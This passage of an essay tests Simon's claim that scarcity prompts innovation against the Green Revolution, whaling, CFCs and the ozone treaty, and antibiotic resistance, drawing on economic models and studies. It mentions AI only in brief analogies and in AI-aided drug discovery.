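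Prices mattered more once the seed existed. Farmers in irrigated districts planted it without being ordered to, because it was profitable. In 1965 India set up a state corporation to buy grain and a commission to recommend minimum prices, so that a farmer who had spent money on fertiliser ran less risk from a glut. These support prices encouraged production, but they were set by officials rather than by the market.

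Prices also determined who benefited. As harvests grew, the real price of food fell through the 1980s and 1990s. Evenson and Gollin's 2003 research summary, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, found that consumers generally gained from this, but farmers gained only where their costs fell by more than their prices. African farmers without suitable new varieties received lower prices for their crops, but their growing costs did not fall.

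### Induced innovation

The theory of induced innovation might still explain the Green Revolution as a response to scarcity. In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued against Malthus that population growth causes farming to improve. As land gets crowded, people leave it fallow for shorter periods and adopt methods that take more work but yield more food. The economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan developed a version based on prices, in which inventors look for ways to use less of whatever is expensive. They breed plants that yield more per hectare where land is scarce and labour is cheap, and build machines where labour is scarce. Hayami and Ruttan argued that the same holds for public laboratories, because farmers press governments for the research that would help them most.

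According to the theory, breeders developed short-stemmed (semi-dwarf) wheat because the price of fertiliser was falling. Suppose a bag of fertiliser adds 100 kg of grain to a plot of tall wheat and 300 kg to a plot of semi-dwarf wheat. If the bag costs as much as 400 kg of grain, nobody buys it, so a stem that can bear heavy fertilising has no extra value. If the price falls to 200 kg, a farmer still loses by fertilising tall wheat but gains 100 kg by fertilising semi-dwarf wheat, which gives breeders a reason to produce it.

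Some evidence supports the theory. The breakthrough in crowded, low-wage Asia was seed that grew more food on the same land, and the economist Theodore Schultz had argued in 1964 that machines would not be profitable there. Evenson and Gollin report that countries with denser rural populations invested more in plant breeding, as Boserup's argument would suggest.

The main evidence against it is that need did not determine which crops improved first. Wheat, rice and maize came first because scientists in rich countries had already studied them for decades. Cassava, millet and sorghum, on which many poor Africans depended, needed far more groundwork. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers tried to save time by bringing Asian and Latin American varieties to Africa, where most of them did badly. Suitable ones arrived only in the 1980s. Hunger in Africa was no less urgent, but urgency could not replace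 decades of missing research. (Even in the United States, farmers in Alabama got hybrid maize about twenty years after farmers in Iowa, because someone had to breed it for Alabama's conditions.)

Induced innovation explains what kind of invention appeared better than it explains when it appeared or why it was funded. High land prices and cheap fertiliser made a short-stemmed plant valuable, but donors funded its development for other reasons, and existing knowledge determined how soon it arrived.

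### Estimates of a world without the new varieties

Evenson and Gollin estimated what would have happened without plant breeding for developing countries. They used a model of world food markets that covers 18 commodities and 37 countries or groups of countries and calculates the prices at which supply meets demand. They removed the productivity gains that breeding had brought to developing countries since 1965, kept rich countries' gains, and recalculated the results for 1999. In a harsher version, they also removed a quarter of developing countries' other productivity gains, assuming these depended partly on the new seed.

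Without the Green Revolution, food crops would have cost 35% to 66% more. The share of young children in developing countries who were malnourished would have been six to eight percentage points higher, meaning 32 to 42 million more malnourished children. In South Asia, the share would have been 12 to 15 points higher. If the international centres had been the only thing missing, national programmes would still have achieved about 60% of the Green Revolution.

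The price increase is modest because in the model higher prices lead rich countries to grow and export more grain, while farmers everywhere plough more land. This is good evidence for the cornucopians. Even if the breeders had failed, trade would have made up part of the loss, and the hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich predicted would probably not have occurred. But poor countries could have imported only what they could afford. The model also assumes that markets reach equilibrium, so it cannot represent a panic like the one in Bangladesh.

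Gollin and colleagues used statistics instead of a market model. They studied 16 crops in 90 developing countries, comparing yields before and after the international centres first released a high-yielding variety of each crop. As a control, they used nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that breeders had neglected. Yields in the two groups followed the same trend before the releases. Ten years after a release, the improved crop's relative yield was 9% higher on average, and after forty years it was 75% higher. The gain grew over time because farmers adopted the new varieties gradually and breeders kept improving them.

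They then calculated how much each country stood to gain from the crops it already grew:

G = Σ aₖsₖ

Here aₖ is the factor by which new varieties raised the yield of crop k, and sₖ is that crop's share of the country's output before 1965. If new varieties raise wheat yields by 60% in a country where wheat is half of output, and the other half is a crop with no new varieties, then G = 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, a gain of 30%. The gain for the developing world as a whole between 1965 and 2010 was 44%.

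Finally, they compared economic growth in countries with larger and smaller predicted gains. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, they estimate, income per person in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, and the cumulative loss would have been about $83 trillion. If it had never come, income might be only half what it is, though they stress that this figure is very uncertain. The income estimates depend on the additional assumption that countries growing wheat and rice would otherwise have developed like the rest. Many of those countries are in Asia, where much else changed after 1965, so the income estimates are less secure than the yield estimates.

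How much the seeds contributed is still disputed. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural science, attributes 36% of Latin America's yield gains to improved varieties and 64% to other inputs. The two are hard to separate, since short-stemmed varieties are valuable largely because they can take more fertiliser. IATP, an American advocacy group, denies that the Green Revolution was a primary cause of falling hunger and complains that Evenson and Gollin argue from the difficulty of imagining an alternative. They did write, in a passage that Mantell (2003) quotes, that it was "unclear what alternative scenario" would have met people's needs with less environmental damage. But they had also simulated an alternative, and the later study found a large effect using a different method. A better reason for caution is that a CGIAR panel commissioned the first study, and Gollin, who worked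 on both, served on that panel while drafting the second.

### Fewer births

The second adaptation was a fall in birth rates. *Green Revolution Counterfactuals* (Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues, 2006) reports that in developing countries, births fell on average from 43.5 per thousand people in 1970 to 31.2 in 2000, and deaths from 17 to 11.3. Subtracting deaths from births gives population growth of 2.65% a year in 1970, enough to double a population in about 26 years, and 1.99% in 2000, enough to double it in about 35.

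Gollin and colleagues find that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010. Malthus's theory implies the opposite, since he expected more food to produce more people. One likely reason the Green Revolution slowed population growth is that better-off parents choose to have fewer children and spend more on each child's schooling. In Evenson and colleagues' model, better nutrition lowers both births and deaths, and women's education lowers births further. Smaller families also meant more workers per child, which accounts for about a fifth of the income gain that Gollin and colleagues estimate.

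Food prices had little direct effect on the fall in birth rates. If anything, they moved in the opposite direction from what Simon's loop would predict, since families had fewer children as food became cheaper and more plentiful.

### Whether the warnings helped

A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts, and the forecaster then looks foolish even though the warning was useful. The Ehrlichs have defended *The Population Bomb* partly by arguing that warnings like theirs led to preventive action.

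Ehrlich's The Population Bomb appeared too late to have prompted the Green Revolution. India and Pakistan had released the new wheat three years earlier, and each new variety took ten years or more to breed. Ehrlich had also said that famine would come despite any crash programme, so he cannot claim that he meant his forecast to prompt a successful one. Earlier fears of famine are more likely to have helped. Gollin and colleagues say that the early research concentrated on countries that seemed at risk of famine and political crisis. Some of the people who funded the new seed did so because they took the danger seriously.

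Ehrlich's failed forecast is thus weak evidence that warnings in general are needless. Likewise, if a predicted AI catastrophe does not happen, we would still need to find out whether people acted on the prediction in time to make a difference.

The book may have had more influence on birth control. *Population decline* reports that it energised a generation of reproductive biologists to study how to regulate fertility. But its predictions were never the consensus among population experts. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* recounts that the demographer Ansley Coale implicitly criticised the book in his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America. He pointed out that a population half the size of America's could still ruin its water and air if nobody restricted pollution.

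The fear of overpopulation also did harm. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* reports that in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India to avert a famine on condition that India speed up its family planning campaign. Ehrlich, whose book appeared two years later, gave this pressure a scientist's backing and went further by supporting compulsory sterilisation for Indian men with three or more children. During the state of emergency of 1975–77, Indian officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under duress.

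Coercion was probably unnecessary as well as cruel. China's birth rate fell steadily through the 1960s and 1970s, before the one-child policy. The government was already promoting birth control, but Our World in Data notes that many other fast-developing countries had similar declines.

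## Whales and the ozone layer: resources nobody owned

Copper and wheat have owners who charge for them, but nobody owned the whales in the open sea or the ozone layer. Whale oil and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer sold at market prices, but those prices did not include the externalities of lost whales and lost ozone. Even so, cornucopians often count the whales as a success.

### Kerosene and the whales

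In the early nineteenth century Americans burned whale oil in their lamps. In the popular story, whales grew scarce, their oil became expensive, and kerosene made from petroleum replaced it in time to save the whales. Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020) observes that people who tell this story are usually claiming that new technology will rescue today's overused resources too.

Substitution helped to end mid-nineteenth-century whaling, but only after whalers had emptied most of the seas they could reach. Pennsylvania's oil boom began in 1859, yet Wagner points out in *Whale blubber and horse manure* that whale oil production fell about a decade before the whaling fleet reached its greatest size, as more ships chased fewer whales. When the Civil War began in 1861, fear of Confederate raiders kept Northern whalers in port. By 1865 kerosene had taken so much of the market that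 a return to whaling was hardly worth the investment.

Whaling revived once there were new ways to catch whales and new uses for them. Engine-driven boats with explosive harpoons could take blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for men in rowing boats. Chemists learned to harden oil into solid fat, and manufacturers turned whale oil into margarine and soap. Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, most of them in the Southern Hemisphere. By the early 1960s they had killed as many sperm whales as in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined, and they killed about as many again in the next ten years. Because petroleum fuelled the whaling ships, an article in Resilience on a 2017 essay by the sociologist Richard York concludes that petroleum sped up the killing.

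Kerosene met people's need for light, but it gave nobody a reason to leave whales alive. When whale oil became useful for something else, the hunting resumed.

### Why an owner might kill every whale

Cherfas, a journalist who reported on international whaling meetings, could not understand why whalers had nearly destroyed their own livelihood. Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, explained it in 1973 by comparing the growth of a whale stock with the growth of money in a bank.

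Suppose one company owns 1,000 whales, and the stock grows by 5% a year. The company can catch 50 whales a year without reducing the stock. Or it can catch and sell all 1,000 at once and bank the money at 10% interest. The interest each year is worth 100 whales, twice the sustainable catch, and the company keeps its capital. Killing the whole stock is more profitable whenever the interest rate is higher than the stock's growth rate.

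This simple version assumes that the price of a whale never changes and that catching one costs nothing. If the price rose by 5% a year, the stock would gain 10% a year in value, as much as the money in the bank, and the owner would lose nothing by waiting. A price signal might protect whales this way. But soap and margarine makers could also use vegetable oils, which limited how far the price of whale oil could rise. Substitution, which relieves shortages in Simon's loop, weakened the owner's reason to keep whales for later.

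Whales also become more expensive to catch as their numbers fall, because they are harder to find. Clark's full model allows for this and sets a stricter test. The owner hunts the stock to extinction if catching the last animals is still profitable and the interest rate is more than twice the stock's maximum growth rate. The 10% in the example is exactly at that threshold. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes Clark's conclusion that an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", but presents research that disagrees. Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and their colleagues used better estimates of fishing effort and found that maximising profit could leave more fish in the sea. This is encouraging for fisheries where sparse stocks are expensive to fish, but it doesn't remove the danger for animals that breed slowly and fetch a high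 price.

A stock that hunters have already depleted may be in even more danger. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers species that die out once their numbers fall below some minimum. If the initial stock is small enough, a sole owner makes more by hunting it to extinction, whatever the interest rate, because the remaining animals produce too few young to be worth waiting for.

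Real whalers had even less reason for restraint than Clark's owner, since any whale that one company spared, another could kill.

### Quotas and the moratorium

The main whaling countries agreed in 1946 to set up the International Whaling Commission, which limited the Antarctic catch. The commission set the limit in "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. The limit capped the total catch but protected no particular species. A crew hunting fin whales would still kill a rare blue whale if it met one, since the fin whales already covered the cost of the voyage. The rising cost of finding the last animals, Clark's brake on extinction, therefore did little to protect blue whales. The commission also set the quotas too high, and Soviet fleets secretly exceeded them.

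Whalers had killed more than 99% of Antarctic blue whales by the time the commission protected them in the mid-1960s. Britain and the Netherlands stopped whaling there in the same decade because it was no longer profitable. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on all commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season. Norway lodged an objection and later resumed commercial hunting, while Japan kept catching whales under scientific permits.

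Scarcity had thus reduced the catch well before the moratorium did. The moratorium helped mainly by stopping fleets from returning whenever a stock recovered enough to be worth hunting. Humpbacks, for example, have since recovered strongly in many regions. Law also prompted some substitution. When the United States banned imports of sperm whale oil in the early 1970s, makers of car transmission fluid, who had relied on it, had to develop a replacement.

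### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable and do not burn, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability made them dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably less productive farms and fisheries.

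Ozone loss did not make CFCs any harder to produce, so they stayed cheap and there was no price signal of the damage. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* uses a climate model to estimate when the loss first became large enough to distinguish from natural variation. In the upper stratosphere, the downward trend in ozone for 1950–1964 was already about eleven times the natural variation.

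Molina and Rowland's warning also gave buyers little reason to pay for something safer. Suppose a manufacturer could spend $10 million switching to a safer chemical and prevent $100 million of harm, spread evenly over the world's 5 billion people. The switch would be worth making, but each person would gain only two cents from it, so no customer would pay noticeably more for the product.

The early responses were therefore cheap. Some companies, including the chemical manufacturer DuPont, removed CFCs from their spray products to protect their reputations, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols from 1978. Pump sprays could replace them at little or no cost. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to freeze other uses, but industry resisted and the proposal lapsed. DuPont had been looking for substitutes since the mid-1970s but largely stopped in the early 1980s, when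 regulation looked unlikely and customers had no reason to buy a more expensive refrigerant.

Two events in 1985 revived the issue. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention. The UN's World Meteorological Organization describes the convention as a framework for cooperation in research and monitoring. It set no limits on CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50% cut by 1998. Governments agreed to that cut before scientists firmly attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988.

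### Which substitutes came first

Accounts differ on whether the treaty produced the substitutes or the substitutes made the treaty possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so an agreement suited them. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, said the protocol was moving industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) gives evidence that helps show which account is right for which uses of ozone-depleting chemicals.

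| Use | Replacement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Pump sprays and other propellants | Available and widely used before 1987 |
| Many industrial uses | Recycling, recovery and less waste | Available before 1987, but spread quickly afterwards |
| Fast-food foam packaging | HCFC-22, an existing chemical | US regulators approved this use in 1988 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Compounds new to the industry | Mostly developed after 1987 |

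Chemists had described many of the replacement molecules in journals decades earlier. But manufacturers still had to learn whether the chemicals were toxic, how they behaved under heat and pressure, and how to adapt existing equipment, such as refrigerators, to use them.

To measure the treaty's effect, Dugoua counted how often US patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. The comparison group was air pollutants with similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Before 1987, few patents mentioned the candidates, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, patents mentioning them rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and articles by about 500%. A different statistical method, which combines several comparison molecules to match the candidates more closely, gives smaller increases of 135% and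 180%.

Dugoua finds that patents rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that the rise became statistically clear only in 1989. If companies had already invented the substitutes and kept them secret until the treaty created a market, they should have filed a burst of patents immediately after signing, since a rival could otherwise have patented the same idea first. Patents also rose about as much for molecules that did not go into consumer appliances, which is evidence against consumer pressure after the discovery of the ozone hole as the cause. Neither test is conclusive, and 14 molecules is a small sample, but together they make it unlikely that the main substitutes were ready before the treaty.

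Dugoua also explains how a modest treaty became strict. Economic theory predicts that countries will sign only agreements that cost them little, and the first target was moderate. But it was binding, because members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban products made with CFCs. Manufacturers therefore invested in alternatives, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut. In amendments of 1990 and 1992, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%.

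### A price created by law

The United States also put a price on ozone damage by taxing CFCs from 1990, with higher rates for chemicals that destroyed more ozone. The base rate was $1.37 a pound, more than the common CFCs had previously cost, and it rose to $5.35 by 1995. CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, was taxed at 0.8 times the base rate, or about $1.10 a pound at first. Congress also wanted the revenue. The treaty's limits made CFCs scarce, which let producers charge more, and the tax captured some of that windfall. Because the limits and the tax operated together, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the decline in CFCs, but American production ran below the legal limit in the early 1990s, which suggests that the tax had some effect of its own.

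Manufacturers responded to this artificial scarcity much as can-makers had responded to expensive tin. A 1983 study estimated that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Dividing the more cautious 135% rise in patents by those figures gives 0.14% to 0.27% more patents for each 1% increase in price. Dugoua cites earlier research on energy that found 0.06% in the short run and 0.35% in the long run. The comparison is rough, but inventors seem to respond about as strongly to a cost created by law as to one that arises in a market.

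This supports the cornucopians' confidence in inventors but undermines their view of what prompts inventors to start work. When tin became scarce, its price rose whether or not anyone understood why. CFCs became expensive only because chemists had identified the damage, governments had believed them, and a treaty had made it costly for countries to stay out. If any of these had been missing, inventors would have had little reason to begin. Companies also had to expect the limit to last, since a refrigerant that takes years to develop is a bad investment if the next government may drop it.

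Rules, like prices, lead inventors to reduce only the harms they cover. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol did not limit HFCs until governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

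A similar gap concerns feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals. Negotiators exempted them because they thought that only about 0.5% escaped and expected production to fall, but the exemption left businesses free to expand their use. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

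### The world without the treaty, and the recovery so far

In 2009 a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without limits on CFCs, in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 two-thirds. At that point, the summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn skin in about five minutes. The simulation probably overstates the damage, because some countries would have imposed their own limits as it grew. But CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so limits that waited for widespread sunburn would have come too late to prevent it.

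The ozone layer is recovering slowly. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 international scientific assessment's projections that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA.

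Weather makes single years a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 ozone hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone loss was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). In 2026 unusually strong winds around the Antarctic helped produce the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged about 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. It could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak (NOAA, 2026).

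Manufacturers and their customers paid for most of the switch away from ozone-depleting substances, while richer countries helped poorer ones through a common fund. In November 2026 governments agreed that the fund would have $695 million for 2027–2029, just over half of it from new contributions. The UN's Ozone Secretariat says countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but governments at the November meeting could not agree on new measures against illegal trade.

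New sources of damage may also appear that the treaty's drafters had no reason to consider. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* estimates that ambitious growth in launches would reduce ozone outside the polar regions by about 0.29%. Ozone there has been recovering by about 0.3% a decade, so the launches would cancel roughly ten years of progress, a loss that the price of a launch also leaves out.

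### Whether ownership would have supplied the price

Cornucopians have a good reply to both histories. They argue that there was no market to fail, because nobody owned the whales or the ozone layer and so nobody could charge for using them up. Simon held that his loop depends on institutions that let people profit from solving a problem. On this view, the remedy is to create owners.

The remedy works for many fisheries. Several countries give each boat a tradable share of the annual catch. Because a share becomes more valuable when the stock grows, fishers gain from leaving fish in the sea. Efficient crews can also buy out wasteful ones. In 2012 the economist Christopher Costello and two colleagues proposed tradable quotas for whales as well. Conservation groups could buy quotas and leave them unused, which would give living whales a price for the first time. That would partly answer Clark's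 argument, which assumes that an owner earns money only from dead whales, but it would help only if conservationists could outbid the whalers.

Even these markets depend on a rule. A share of the catch is valuable because a government has capped the total and stops anyone without a share from fishing. If the cap is too high, as the Antarctic whaling quotas were, owners can trade their shares efficiently while the population collapses.

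Owning the ozone layer is much harder to imagine. Nobody can fence off a piece of it or exclude one person from its protection. An owner would have to charge every CFC user in the world, including those in countries whose courts did not recognise the claim. Victims could not easily sue instead, because a skin cancer may appear decades after the emission and nobody can trace it to a particular refrigerator. Many of the people at risk were not yet born and could not bargain. These obstacles apply to any harm that is worldwide and has no identifiable price, including an AI catastrophe.

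Tradable rights played a part in protecting the ozone layer. The United States divided its permitted CFC production among companies and let them trade their allowances, so that those that could cut production most cheaply would cut first. But the allowances had a price only because governments had already limited how much could be produced.

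## Antibiotics and bacteria that evolve resistance

Antibiotics are drugs that kill bacteria or stop them from growing. The more people use an antibiotic, the more common resistant bacteria become. This violates the fourth condition for Simon's loop because the problem adapts to the response, even though bacteria don't think or plan. By contrast, a substitute for tin works as well in its fiftieth year as in its first, and CFCs did not change when governments restricted them.

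### How a drug selects for resistance

Suppose an infection contains 10 billion bacteria, and one cell in every 100 million has a chance mutation that protects it from a particular drug. About 100 of the bacteria are then resistant before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the rest, which had been competing with those 100 for food and space. If the immune system does not kill the survivors and they double every hour, the population returns to 10 billion in about 27 hours. Nearly all of these bacteria are resistant, and the patient can pass them on.

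The mutation may alter the part of the cell that the drug attacks, or help the cell pump the drug out. Other bacteria make an enzyme that destroys the drug. Many resistance genes sit on small loops of DNA that pass from one bacterium to another, even between species, so a strain can acquire resistance that evolved elsewhere.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a timeline in 2019 from which these dates come:

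| Antibiotic | Introduced | Resistance first recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 1941 | 1942 |
| Vancomycin | 1958 | 1988 |
| Methicillin | 1960 | 1960 |
| Cefotaxime | 1980 | 1983 |
| Imipenem | 1985 | 1996 |
| Daptomycin | 2003 | 2004 |
| Ceftazidime-avibactam | 2015 | 2015 |

Vancomycin lasted longest, probably in part because doctors used it little until the 1980s. A drug can remain useful after resistance to it is first recorded. Doctors still prescribe daptomycin and ceftazidime-avibactam, for example, because many infections respond to them.

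Doctors reserve carbapenems, a group of antibiotics, for infections that resist other drugs. By 1996 some *Klebsiella*, gut bacteria that can cause pneumonia, were making KPC, an enzyme that destroys carbapenems. Chemists later developed avibactam, which blocks KPC and so protects an older antibiotic, ceftazidime. Doctors found *Klebsiella* resistant to the combination in the year it was introduced. A new antibiotic can replace one that has stopped working, but it too works for a limited time because its use promotes resistance.

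### Deaths now and in 2050

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) provides the main estimates of the harm. Resistance caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021, counting only people who would have lived if their infections had responded to treatment. Counting everyone who died with a resistant infection, including those whom a working drug might not have saved, raises the estimate to 4.71 million. The paper's forecasts for 2050 are about 1.9 million deaths a year on the first measure and 8.2 million on the second.

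Long-range forecasts of this kind deserve some caution. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* still repeats an older projection of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times the newer forecast of deaths caused by resistance. *The Global Impact of Bacterial Antimicrobial Resistance*, a commentary on the study, reports that deaths from resistance have fallen by more than half among children under five since 1990 but risen by 80% among people over 70. Vaccines and better sanitation probably explain much of the fall among children, since they prevent infections that would otherwise need treatment.

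New drugs may not be the most effective response. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while a regular supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11 million. The first figure includes deaths from infections that are not resistant, so the two are not strictly comparable.

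### Why a good new antibiotic sells badly

The inventor of a substitute for tin earns more as more people switch to it. But doctors try to use a new antibiotic as little as possible, so that it will still work when older drugs fail. NHS England describes the ideal as a drug that companies develop and manufacture but do not release until patients need it, and no company can support itself on sales of such a drug.

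New drug companies generally aim for about $300 million in revenue a year, according to *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* (2019), an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. A drug that doctors gave to 100,000 patients a year could reach that at $3,000 per patient, but if they reserved it for 5,000 patients with no alternative, the price would have to be $60,000.

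Insurance is one obstacle to the price rising as far as a cornucopian might expect. American insurers often pay hospitals a fixed sum per admission, so an expensive antibiotic comes out of the hospital's budget. Another obstacle is that many of the people who benefit never take the drug. Surgery and chemotherapy are safer because a reserve drug exists, but nobody pays the manufacturer for that added safety.

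Paying companies by volume also rewards overuse. A company loses little from resistance that appears after its patent expires, so it has a reason to sell as much as it can before then. Colin Clark's whale owner had a similar reason to kill the stock early. A longer patent would weaken this incentive, but resistance to one drug often extends to related drugs that rivals sell, so no single company owns the effectiveness they are all using up.

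### Achaogen

The Californian company Achaogen spent 15 years developing antibiotics against resistant bacteria, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antibiotics Aren’t Profitable Enough for Big Pharma to Make More* (2019). Its drug plazomicin works against carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria, which can kill up to half of the people they infect. The company received about $225 million for the drug's development, and US regulators approved plazomicin in June 2018 for complicated urinary tract infections.

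Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin earned $800,000 between its launch in July 2018 and the end of that year, according to BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers*. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019) reports that the company had a net loss of $186 million for 2018. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

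At $800,000 every six months, plazomicin would have earned $1.6 million a year, about half of 1% of the $300 million target. It would have needed 140 years to bring in the $225 million, even with no running costs. Sales of a new drug often start slowly, so this calculation is pessimistic, but Achaogen could not raise enough money to wait for sales to grow. In January 2020 a Chinese company paid $4.5 million for the Chinese rights, according to Hogan Lovells (2020), the law firm that handled the sale.

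Copper companies also went bankrupt in the 1980s, but copper's price recovered and gave investors a reason to return. Antibiotics have no comparable rebound. Sales of a reserve drug grow only after older drugs fail and more patients become hard to treat. A company that starts work then may need ten years or more to produce a new drug.

Low sales can also mean that a drug adds little. Merck has stopped selling Recarbrio, a combination of imipenem and a KPC blocker, in the United States. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* quotes Brad Spellberg, the chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, who considered it too similar to its rivals and said, "This drug was never going to be used." But Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University expected doctors to miss it for some infections with *Pseudomonas*, another hard-to-treat bacterium. Plazomicin also competed with other drugs for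 few patients, so ordinary competition may partly explain its failure. However, a drug that looks redundant today may be needed once bacteria resist its rivals, and sales do not pay its maker for that possible future use.

### Fewer candidates, but faster discovery

The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) counts the antibacterial drugs in development, using data up to February 2025. The number in clinical trials or awaiting approval fell from 97 in 2023 to 90, according to CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics*. Fifty are traditional antibiotics, and the others include antibodies and viruses that attack bacteria. Only 15 of the 90 are innovative and only 5 target critical drug-resistant bacteria, according to ESCMID's *WHO reports on antibacterial agents diagnostics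 and AMR surveillance*.

*Antimicrobial drug pricing*, which Pfizer employees helped write, cites 2020 figures showing that companies were developing 43 new antimicrobials and 4,720 cancer drugs that act through the immune system. Expected revenue must explain part of that difference, although the science is also hard. NHS England notes that scientists have discovered no new class of antibiotics since the 1980s.

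AI could speed up the discovery of antibiotics. In August 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by James Collins reported using generative AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds, which software screened for activity against bacteria. In one part of the project, the researchers made 22 compounds aimed at *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and bloodstream infections. Six showed strong activity, and one of them cleared a methicillin-resistant skin infection in mice. Another compound worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea. Both appear to attack bacteria in ways that existing antibiotics do not.

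Faster discovery matters because new drugs have to keep pace with resistance. If the world wants five working reserve drugs and each lasts ten years, it needs a new one every two years. AI might make that rate affordable by making candidates cheaper to find. But a compound that works in mice still has to go through human trials, and plazomicin failed commercially after passing them. More discoveries could also reduce each drug's revenue. Clancy and Nguyen, whose analysis CIDRAP described in 2019, expected market prospects to worsen as regulators approved more drugs for the same infections.

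### Paying for availability

One remedy is to pay a company for keeping a drug available, regardless of how much doctors use it. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began doing this in July 2022, when it agreed to pay up to £10 million a year each for the antibiotics ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol, according to *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives*. In the expanded scheme, a panel scores each drug and assigns it a fee of £5 million to £20 million a year from England, with smaller sums from the other British nations. Because the fee does not rise with use, the company gains nothing by encouraging unnecessary prescriptions.

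The panel has to estimate a value that cannot be read from market prices. *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials* (2025) reports that the experts who valued the first two drugs faced "profound uncertainty" about the health benefits. Hayek praised prices because they spare buyers this kind of calculation, but the price of a drug that doctors deliberately hold in reserve does not contain the information buyers need.

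England's fees are also small compared with what a company needs. Even £20 million is roughly a tenth of the $300 million target, so other countries would have to contribute. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Everything you need to know about the NHS antibiotic subscription model* reports that the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, warned that the two lowest fees would not stimulate further research.

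The NHS has been slow to expand its subscription scheme. It invited bids in August 2024 and expected to finalise contracts in March 2026, but *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026) reports a later start. The pilot paid for two drugs that companies had already developed, so it could not show whether subscriptions attract new research. Rebecca Glover, a resistance specialist at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, complained in 2023 that nobody had published a robust evaluation. Sweden has had encouraging early results with subscription-style payments for fosfomycin, according to *Policy options for sustainable access to off-patent antibiotics in Europe*, but because fosfomycin is an old drug, these results concern supply rather than the development of new antibiotics.

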